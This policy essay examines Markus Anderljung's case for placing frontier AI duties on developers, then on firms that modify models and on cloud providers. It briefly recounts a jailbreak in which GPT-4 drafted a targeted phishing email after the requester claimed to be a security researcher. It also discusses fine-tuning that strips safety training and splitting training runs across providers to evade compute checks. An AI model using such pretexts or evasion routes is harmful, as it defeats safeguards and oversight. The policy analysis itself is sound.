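# Markus Anderljung on who should carry the duties of frontier AI regulation: developers, deployers and hosts

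## Why Anderljung puts the main duties on developers

Markus Anderljung is Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. His GovAI staff profile, *Markus Anderljung*, also lists a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office and a role as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

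Anderljung thinks the main legal duties for the most capable AI models should fall on the companies that build them, rather than on the businesses that put them to use. A hypothetical medical chatbot illustrates the different roles. A compute provider, usually a cloud company, rents chips to a developer, which uses them to train a foundation model. This is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The developer may keep the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) on servers it controls and sell API access, so that customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Or it may publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change it. A model host such as Amazon Bedrock or Hugging Face often passes the model on to others. A medical software firm then trains the model a little further on clinical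 text, which makes the firm a downstream developer. A hospital that buys the finished chatbot and puts it on its website without altering the model is a deployer. Finally, a patient asks the chatbot about a rash.

A regulator could attach duties anywhere along this route. It might choose the hospital, which is easy to find, already answers to health regulators, and knows what its patients ask. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that many existing and proposed AI rules took roughly this approach, focusing on the setting in which someone uses a model, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The paper considered such rules valuable but insufficient for frontier AI models, which it defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

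The paper has 24 authors, who state that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The better source for Anderljung's own opinions is the long interview he gave 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, when the paper came out in 2023.

### Why rules on the hospital come too late

The problem begins in training, because developers can forecast quite well how a bigger model will do on its training objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, but are much worse at forecasting which skills it will gain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung gives the example of arithmetic: models do very badly at multiplying three-digit numbers until, at some larger size, they quite suddenly manage it. Some researchers call such jumps a mirage, an effect of scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Anderljung and colleagues reply that right or wrong is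 often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother score would have predicted the jump. That reply seems good enough for a regulator's purposes, since the jumps surprise developers even if they are an effect of the scoring.

People also discover unexpected capabilities after a model is released. Users found that models solved many problems better when asked to reason step by step, and improved further with access to a calculator or a search engine. Suppose the model behind the hospital's chatbot turns out to be good at designing pathogens. A rule on hospitals would not address this risk, because the hospital was never going to make a pathogen. Some other customer of the same model might, and that customer would be outside any regulated sector and impossible for legislators to identify in advance.

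Even if the developer spots the capability and trains the model to refuse, people can get round the refusals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung describes how a colleague got GPT-4 to draft a phishing email aimed at a particular politician by telling it that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks. Such requests are hard to refuse because real cybersecurity researchers make them too. A rule could oblige the hospital to keep its chatbot to medical questions, but it wouldn't affect the same model behind a different interface, where someone more patient could keep trying prompts to get past the refusals.

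Capabilities also spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how fast capabilities have spread. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week users had posted them on the open web. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that beat it. An open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took two years. Models can also spread through theft, even before they are released.

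A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can withdraw the model after release, as two episodes from the summer of 2026 show. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, describes both in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East. The US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, and it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

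Anderljung worries that a developer could release a model with safeguards, and that someone could then find a dangerous capability the safeguards don't cover. By then, the weights would have spread widely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he concludes that this calls for "regulation that happens a little bit earlier in the chain" than the point at which somebody uses a model.

The argument depends mostly on the spread of capabilities. If developers could always recall a model, an unexpected dangerous capability or a broken safeguard would do harm but could be fixed, and regulators could wait for problems to appear before acting. The argument doesn't extend to every harm. When a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, a health regulator can trace the harm to a hospital and its supplier, and nothing above shows that the developer of the base model should be held responsible.

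### Which models, and what their developers would owe

The regime would cover a handful of models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a possible threshold of 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training compute, which was probably more than any model had used at the time. They estimate that this much compute would cost at least around $100 million. A developer knows its planned compute before training begins, which is when the duties should start, and a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for compliance. They admit that they have no definition of the covered models that they fully trust. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly dangerous models. They raise the possibility of lowering the threshold over time. They also concede that if millions of actors could afford to build such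 models, regulators might do better to put more of their effort into how people use them.

For the models it covers, the paper proposes four duties.

The developer assesses risk during and right after training. It tests for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning whether the model reliably does what its users and developer intend. A capability counts as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly easier than it already was. Anderljung acknowledges in the 80,000 Hours interview that when testers try hard to make a model do something bad and fail, they become only somewhat more confident that it can't.

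Outside auditors and red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave) then check the work, for which they need expertise, enough time and realistic access. Anderljung said that OpenAI had used around 50 red-teamers over six months on GPT-4. He called this pretty good but probably inadequate, even for GPT-4.

The results have to decide whether and how the developer releases the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four levels:

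| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Releases it with no extra limits under frontier rules |
| None found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature at human level without new insights | Limits transfer of the weights to high-risk parties and watches closely, for perhaps 12 months |
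| Severe risk, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines and could also predict pathogens that evade them | Checks who its customers are, restricts fine-tuning, bars some applications |
| Severe risk it cannot reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keeps it back, guards it from theft, considers deleting it |

The developer should keep monitoring the model after release. It might repeat a light version of the assessment every three months and before any large update, and it should be able to withdraw the model quickly. A developer that has published the weights cannot do that, so the paper says that developers may need to hold back open release of frontier models until they can show it is safe, though it also calls open-sourcing an important public good.

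### From voluntary standards to licences

Companies could adopt all of this voluntarily, which the paper describes as a welcome start but probably not enough. In the interview, Anderljung explains that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A stronger option is to write the standards into law and give a supervisory authority the power to demand information, inspect sites, publish the names of offenders, fine them and shut them out of the market.

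All of those penalties come after an offence, whereas the paper's deployment licence would require a company to show that it had met the safety standards before releasing a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must before selling a medicine. In most AI law the "deployer" is the hospital, but here "deployment" means the developer's own release of the model, so the licence binds the developer. The hospital would need no frontier licence, but it would still have to follow its own sector's rules, which Anderljung and colleagues say could and should continue to apply.

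A second licence could cover training itself. Models can pose risks before release, since thieves can steal them and companies often use them internally or try them on contractors first. To get this licence, a company might have to show good security and a risk assessment for the planned training run. The US already requires something similar of people who fly experimental aircraft or handle certain dangerous pathogens.

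The paper presents licensing as an option, warranted only for the highest-risk activities and possibly excessive for the systems of 2023. Anderljung himself goes further. He told 80,000 Hours that some co-authors were less certain about the licensing regime, but that he felt "pretty confident that this would be good". His favourite version would require a licence to be a frontier developer, another for each release and "probably" one for each training run. He would have introduced the regime that day if he could, but if guaranteed a choice between that day and a year later, he leaned, without confidence, towards waiting the year because tests for dangerous capabilities were still crude.

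He doesn't expect licences to contain dangerous capabilities for good. Computing gets cheaper, and models a generation or two behind the frontier will end up in general circulation. What licences buy, on his account, is a gap between the tightly held models and the freely available ones, during which society can find out what is coming and prepare defences. (Somebody also has to catch unlicensed training runs, and he would have cloud providers check large customers for a licence.)

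### Two objections

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot make every later use safe, because whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. The same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that a model developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, but that the firm building the clinical product cannot easily find flaws it has inherited from the base model.

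This argument is right as a case against putting *all* duties on developers, but Anderljung doesn't hold that view. It is a stronger objection to his programme in the middle of the table above, where a model has both severe risks and good uses. There the developer has to tell the vaccine researcher from someone who would misuse the model, and the phishing example suggests that it often can't do this from the conversation. The paper proposes that developers find out who their customers are. That may work, but it gives developers considerable say over who can use the best models.

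The other objection comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who accept that duties belong upstream but dispute what should trigger them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that the law should cover large AI companies, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research, instead of particular models or uses. They think rules on use can burden innovation as heavily as rules on models do, because compliance costs put customers off. But they mainly object to the compute threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves when it gets more computing time to think about a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether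 the total should include the compute that generated synthetic training data, or a failed run that the company had to restart.

These are serious problems for the 10^26 marker, and they have grown since 2023. They are much less of a problem for Anderljung's choice of who should carry the duties, because a frontier AI company and a frontier model developer are the same firm, and his preferred regime already includes a licence for the company. The company-based approach adds coverage of risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an insider sabotaging safety-critical systems or leaking algorithmic secrets. But a small firm with a very efficient method could build something dangerous without ever reaching the approach's spending trigger.

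### Concentrated power and capture

Licences are meant to keep some people out, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that this could concentrate power in the few companies that hold them. Governments, especially corrupt or authoritarian ones, could also abuse the power to decide who may build AI. And since the people who understand the technology mostly work for the companies, regulators may come to share the industry's views, which economists call regulatory capture. The paper's own co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues suggest drawing on independent expertise, involving many interest groups in rulemaking, and requiring "cooling off" periods before regulators may take jobs in the industry.

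Anderljung thinks the worry about regulatory capture is "a bit overblown". He told 80,000 Hours that many rules raise barriers to entry and that the pharmaceutical industry benefits from some of them. For him, the test is whether companies can bend the rules so far that society would be better off without any, and he doubts that this happens often. His evidence is thin. It consists mainly of some American utility boards that industry people came to dominate and that governments later reformed, and he says he doesn't know this history well. He does take seriously two alternatives that are more decentralised. Sector regulators could share the work, since a company would find many agencies harder to capture than one, and courts could hold developers liable for harm. He wants liability to play an important part but doesn't think it would be enough on its own.

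He also believes that AI executives who ask for regulation mostly mean it. They could have a self-interested motive too, other than regulatory capture. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research on competing AI firms suggesting that a company may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to cut corners when rivals do. That fits Anderljung's case against self-regulation.

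### What happens when rules bind only one layer

Something similar can happen between a developer and the firm that builds on its model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this with a game-theoretic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In the simplest version, a developer brings a product to safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀², and a downstream firm then raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The product earns rβ₁, of which the developer takes a share δ. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either firm or both, and a firm drops out if it would lose money.

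If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly, then without rules each firm contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires 0.49 from the downstream firm, slightly less than the total the market already delivered. The developer can then stop spending on safety, because the downstream firm will still find it just worthwhile to supply the whole 0.49 alone. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

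| Minimum safety level | Developer's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream firm only, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream firm only, 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer only, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.5, downstream firm 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

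Laufer and colleagues use the floor of 0.49 and the joint floors in the last row as examples; the other rows follow from the same formulas. They prove that in this simple game some weak downstream rule backfires for any split of the revenue, unless one firm takes all of it. With both floors in place, each firm invests knowing that the other must too, and both earn more than they did without rules. An informal agreement could not have achieved this, because the downstream firm moves last and would earn more by cutting its contribution.

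Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in a version where firms choose performance as well as safety, and found the same two effects. In one example with a single developer and three downstream firms, a rule on the downstream firms alone lowered safety in two of the three domains. A rule on the developer alone raised it slightly in all three, and rules on both did best.

This gives Anderljung useful but limited support from an unexpected side. His case rests on what hospitals and their suppliers cannot foresee or control, whereas this one rests on what developers will stop paying for if somebody else has to. But a floor at or above the level the market already delivers cannot backfire, and in the table a strict rule on the downstream firm alone reaches the same safety as rules on both, though it wipes out that firm's profit. The model also treats safety as one quantity that either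 firm can supply, and it leaves out malicious users and leaked weights. If a medical software company cannot remove a dangerous capability from the AI model it buys, a rule that binds only that company will do worse than it does in the table. The results also don't support regulating developers and leaving everyone downstream alone.

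## When duties should reach firms that modify a model

A medical software firm that trains an existing model further on clinical text does more than use the model, but far less than the original developer did. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider when the law should place duties on such firms. All three work at GovAI, and they reached their conclusions jointly. They assume that governments will regulate the original developers in any case, and they write mainly with the EU and the UK in mind.

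Williams and colleagues' proposals leave out deployers, such as a hospital that uses a purchased chatbot unchanged. If the hospital trains the model on its own clinical notes, it becomes a downstream developer. The line between the two is blurry because the proposals define modification very broadly. The definition covers fine-tuning (further training, usually on a much smaller dataset) and scaffolding (software around a model that, for instance, lets it work as an agent), and the examples include prompting. By that standard, a hospital that writes a page of standing instructions for its chatbot has modified a model. Williams and colleagues keep the definition broad on purpose and narrow it later, when they decide who should have duties.

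They have to narrow it because there are so many downstream developers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of other models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinationals, whereas Anderljung's licences would bind only a handful of companies.

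### How a modification adds risk

A modification can weaken a model's safeguards or raise its capabilities. Williams and colleagues review research showing that modification can cheaply undo a model's safety training, sometimes by accident, while leaving most of its abilities intact.

For capabilities, they rely on *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which measures many kinds of improvement on one scale. If a modification raises a model's score, the "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times more training compute the model would have needed to reach that score unmodified. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the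 gain was more than 20. The extra training used around 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Most of the modifications in that survey had a gain above five, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. A gain of five on one test also doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute. For example, giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic but not much else.

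Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that training a model to reason at length before it answers produces a gain of roughly ten on several mathematics and science tests, probably for less than 20% more training compute. The estimate is very uncertain. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering. OpenAI and Anthropic did this training on their own models, so the result is weak evidence of what a customer could do.

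Better evidence comes from Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model made by further training Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the further training raised the score on Cursor's own benchmark from 36.0 to 61.3, close to the 63.9 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On a third test, of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 barely beat Moonshot's own figure for the unmodified model. Cursor's benchmark draws on its own engineers' work, so it probably favors a model trained for Cursor's editor. However, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that a successor on the same base came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind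 systems using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote, in a post that Dataconomy reproduces, that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, whereas the 2023 survey found that modifications typically used less than 1% of the original model's compute. This partly helps regulators, because few firms can afford modifications on that scale and a rule based on compute could catch them. But the same rule would miss someone who strips out a model's safeguards using little compute.

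Williams and colleagues admit that verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a given harm, and that journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without checking whether somebody had altered the underlying model. Their closest examples are deepfakes, which modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have made more realistic, but they don't know whether the deepfakes in the news came from modified models. So the case for new duties rests mostly on harm that modification could cause.

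### Who should carry the duty

One option is to regulate downstream developers directly. A regulator could then act against the firm that made a dangerous change without waiting for the original developer to respond. Well-meaning firms would know what the law required of them, and even a light duty to register would show regulators which firms are modifying which models.

Extending duties to firms that modify a model would make the regime much larger. Compliance burdens small firms most, and they might leave the market, or ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. Williams and colleagues also worry about the quality of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. There may not be enough experts to write or check one for every firm, and a downstream developer may know too little about the original model to tell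 what its own changes have done.

A legislator could shrink the regime by covering only some downstream developers, but no single criterion picks out the right ones. Williams and colleagues want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't catch too many people. Their candidates each fail somewhere:

| Criterion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the firm | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
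| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; firms can stop just under the line |
| Fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials | Targets riskier changes | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Nobody knows it until after the modification |

Another option is to make the original developer guard against the risks of modification. Regulators could require it to test what modifications might do to its model, leave a safety margin for them, vet customers who want to make large changes, and monitor fine-tuning through its API. They could also require it to block any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the compute that trained the model, or to run extra checks before allowing it. EU law imposes similar duties on sellers of certain chemicals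 that can be used to make bombs. They must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases.

This keeps the regime small, and many developers say they do some of it already. But developers can't foresee every change customers will make, and if a customer makes a model dangerous, the regulator may have no power over that customer.

Instead of passing new rules on modification, governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue those whose carelessness harms them. Guidance needs no legislation and lets a government try out requirements before making them binding. Courts may also consult it when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tort law can cover risks that legislators did not foresee, and it costs a firm little unless somebody is harmed. But small firms may never adopt the guidance, and a victim will struggle to prove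 what went wrong inside a model that only its makers understand. Tort law also develops slowly. An earlier article that Anderljung co-wrote in 2024 treated American tort law as a supplement to regulation, and Williams and colleagues take much the same view here.

### Guidance now, downstream duties last

Williams and colleagues recommend all three approaches, in sequence. They want governments to start now by issuing guidance that advises downstream developers to work only with models that come with proper documentation and a way to report incidents, and to assess any change they suspect has added risk. The original developers would publish which modifications they prohibit, suggest ways to test a modified model, and warn customers whose changes look dangerous.

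Governments that regulate developers should require them to consider modification in their risk assessments. Developers would have to identify which changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and put safeguards in place where feasible.

Duties on downstream developers would follow only after that, and only for some of them. Williams and colleagues want governments to watch for harms involving foundation models and investigate whether modified versions caused them. If enough such harms occur despite the guidance and the upstream developers' duties, the case for regulating downstream developers gets stronger.

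This order is sensible for ordinary harms, where a regulator can learn from a few bad cases what to prohibit. It fits less well with Anderljung's own argument for regulating developers early, that dangerous capabilities spread too fast to wait for harm. A modified open-weight model spreads just as easily as the original. The evidence may also never arrive, because whatever makes verified harms scarce today will keep them scarce. Nobody can trace an incident to a modified model without knowing that somebody modified it.

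Cursor's case shows how easily this information goes missing. The company did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and the connection came out only after Kimi employees looked into the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". Nothing harmful followed, but a regulator investigating an incident would have started with the wrong company. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators might make downstream developers keep records like those required by EU food law, under which a business must be able to identify whom it got a product from and whom it supplied. It seems sensible to introduce record-keeping, and perhaps registration of the largest modifications, well before the other downstream duties, because both are fairly cheap and the monitoring that is supposed to justify those duties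 may not work without them.

### The proposed test

Williams and colleagues sketch a three-question test for which downstream developers to cover once downstream duties become necessary. A developer would be covered if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two.

A downstream developer has duties under this scheme only if the original model is regulated. The aim is to stop people from undermining the rules on developers, without extending those rules to unregulated models. A hospital that tunes a small model below the regime's threshold would therefore have none of these duties.

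A downstream developer that intentionally or knowingly alters a model's safeguards in a significant way is covered without any further test. One example is a firm that deliberately removes a frontier model's refusals. A hospital that tunes a frontier model on clinical notes doesn't meet this condition, though it may have weakened the safeguards without meaning to or knowing it. There could be an exemption if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

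**Does the downstream developer have other reason to think the change could have created an unacceptable risk?** This question is a backstop for changes that leave the safeguards alone. Signs might include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk domains, or the use of a great deal of compute. As an illustration, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a very high compute marker, such as 10% of the threshold that brings a developer into the regime. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that would be 10^25. (The EU has since adopted its own marker, one-third of the original model's training compute.)

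The hospital would fall far below that figure, and better summaries of clinical notes don't help anyone make a weapon. The hospital should therefore fall outside the test, though data protection law still applies to the patient records it trains on. The only doubt is what "high-risk domains" means. If legislators included medicine, the test would cover many harmless projects, so the law would have to name specific domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

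The firm that removed the safeguards would have to register with the authority, saying which model it had modified, how, and what it meant to do with the result. It would also have to show either that the change doesn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk. The first is easiest to show when the original developer's safety case still holds, which is unlikely here if that case relied on the missing safeguards. The firm has a better chance of showing the second. For example, a security company that removes refusals so that a model can attack its clients' systems in authorised tests could keep that model in a closed environment. Similarly, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate, which covers both the new part and the effect of the change on the whole aircraft.

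A criminal won't register, but the duties give the regulator a legal ground to act once it finds the model. At present, removing safeguards typically breaches the developer's terms of use, which leaves enforcement to the developer.

Because the test depends on what a firm knows, it gives the hospital a reason not to check whether its tuning has damaged the safeguards. A warning from the original developer would help, since the hospital could then hardly claim ignorance. But a developer that has published its model's weights won't usually know what the hospital is doing.

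The first question also assumes that the dangerous part of a model comes from its original developer, but three-quarters of Composer 2's compute came later. Suppose a regime covers models above 10^26 FLOP. One company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another adds 9 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company exceeded it alone. Because the original model is unregulated, the test exempts the second company. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a less advanced model could become dangerous if somebody enhanced it enough, yet the test leaves out this case. Counting the total compute, whoever paid for it, would include it.

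### Open weights, subsidiaries and bans

The sequence relies heavily on the original developer, whose controls mostly stop working when it publishes a model's weights. The developer can't monitor or limit fine-tuning on other people's computers, or withdraw anyone's access. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the upstream duties would be impractical for open-weight models, though they think testing before release and clear advice on safe modification could still help.

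OpenAI did such testing voluntarily in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its staff modified the larger model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the modified versions stayed below "High", a capability level in the company's own safety framework. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below that level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly extended what was possible in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

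This is close to what the upstream duty would require, and it shows that a developer can meet part of that duty for an open-weight model. But OpenAI set the pass mark itself, and a test before release can only cover modifications already known at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after initial training triple efficiency each year. If outsiders could achieve the same with a published model, the safety margin would need to allow for a ninefold gain after two years, and the developer couldn't recall the model if the margin proved too small. The only strong upstream control for open-weight models is therefore the decision whether to publish, and the case for downstream duties is stronger than their place at the end of the sequence implies.

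If the law prohibited a developer from training on certain data but did not bind downstream developers, the developer could set up a separate company to do that training. Williams and colleagues suggest holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work. That should cover a wholly owned subsidiary, but it is less clear that it would cover an independent customer whose risky modifications the developer merely finds profitable. To cover that customer, a regulator would need to place duties on it directly.

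The last weakness is that developers may forbid too much. A developer that must answer for its customers' modifications but earns little from each customer can comply most cheaply by banning fine-tuning altogether. The hospital would then lose a useful tool because of a risk it never posed. Williams and colleagues fear that this would stifle innovation and entrench the power of the original developers, and that the monitoring needed for compliance could turn into widespread surveillance of customers.

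Developers may also have a commercial reason to be strict. Cursor sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while competing with both companies, and it built its rival product on an open-weight model. A developer in OpenAI's or Anthropic's position could cite safety when it refuses to let a customer train a competing model. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators help developers by publishing guidance on which modifications are dangerous, and this guidance could also limit such refusals. Without a limit, strict rules on closed models would push customers towards open-weight ones, where the developer has the least control over what customers do.

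## What cloud providers, API access and model hosts can do

A licence requirement for frontier developers only works if somebody notices when a company trains without one. In a forum comment on the 2023 paper, Anderljung suggested that cloud providers might have to check whether a customer buying more than a certain amount of compute holds the relevant licence, or confirm that the customer isn't training a model above a certain size. He offered this as an example of how to catch offenders, and added that he was unsure about a lot of things.

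*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at greater length for using chips in this way. Anderljung is one of its eight primary authors, out of 19 in total. The authors say they differ a good deal over which of its policy ideas, if any, would be desirable, so the paper is better evidence of the reasoning he shares than of the measures he would adopt.

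### Why chips are a practical place to check

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and once a file has spread online, deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. But whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability.

Large clusters of chips are also detectable, because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are quantifiable, because anyone with access can count them and look up how fast they run. Very few firms make them. When the paper came out, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. A few large cloud companies rented out much of the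 capacity, so a regulator could work through them instead of searching for every customer.

This kind of check would affect only a tiny share of computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

A frontier model is hardest to hide during training, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen for a single copy. Sastry and colleagues expect any frontier regime to include rules on deployment, but they don't think those rules would be enough against the most severe risks. Regulators can't find every copy of a leaked model. They could concentrate on the copies that run power grids or serve millions of people, but harm can spread far from where a model runs. For example, someone might use a model once, in private, to design a pathogen, and the design could then circulate without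 the model.

### What a provider can see

Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold that the 2023 paper suggested. Renting them for that long would cost around $390 million at $5.60 per chip-hour, which Sastry and colleagues took as a long-term rental price in 2024.

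*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what the provider would learn about such a customer, drawing on interviews with six commercial providers and on several companies' privacy policies. Anderljung gave feedback on the paper but didn't co-write it.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals about the 290-day rental |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes, though a customer can fake much of it | Who claims to be renting the chips |
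| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Whether the customer could have reached 10^26 |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the model is learning, and whether anyone has tested it |

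A provider can check a customer's licence using identity and billing records, but confirming that the customer *isn't* training a large model is harder. The same 10,000 chips could train ten models using 10^25 operations each, or answer questions from the public. To tell these uses apart, the provider has to look at chip activity and network traffic. Large training runs keep the chips steadily busy and produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, with little internet traffic, while a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet.

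Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but they warn that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they are doing, that software check the declarations, and that staff follow up doubtful cases.

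A customer could also split the run between two providers. If it spent 145 days with each, each would record only 5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so hiding one below the threshold would take more than ten providers, and few providers are big enough. That is a good answer for a run of 10^27 operations, but not for a run of 10^26, which could be hidden with two providers. Their other suggestion, that providers measure the rate of use as well as the total, works better here because a customer with 10,000 busy chips is computing at the pace of a frontier run even if it leaves halfway through.

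Heim and colleagues would give providers more to do than Anderljung's comment does. Besides checking customers, providers would protect models from theft and keep records that investigators could use after an incident. They might also refuse large amounts of compute until a customer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval, and pause a run that exceeds what the approval allows. Heim and colleagues present these measures as a complement to rules on developers. They couldn't replace those rules, because a provider can't tell whether a model is safe from the number of operations used to make it.

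The scheme is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their cloud providers. Such companies have good reasons not to report themselves or each other. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. This gap matters less than it might seem because regulators already know that Google trains frontier models, and cloud checks are most useful for finding companies they don't know about. But those companies may also be the most willing to rent chips in a country that doesn't check, which is why Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs international agreement.

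### The privacy cost of seeing more

A regulator might want to know whether a licensed developer ran the required safety tests, or whether it trained on data about dangerous viruses. A cloud provider could find out only by reading the developer's code and data, which may include trade secrets and personal information. Heim and colleagues consider such direct access unacceptable.

Heim and colleagues put more hope in "confidential computing". Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area in which a customer can run a program and then prove something about it without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might show that its model had been through a particular test while keeping the model secret. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

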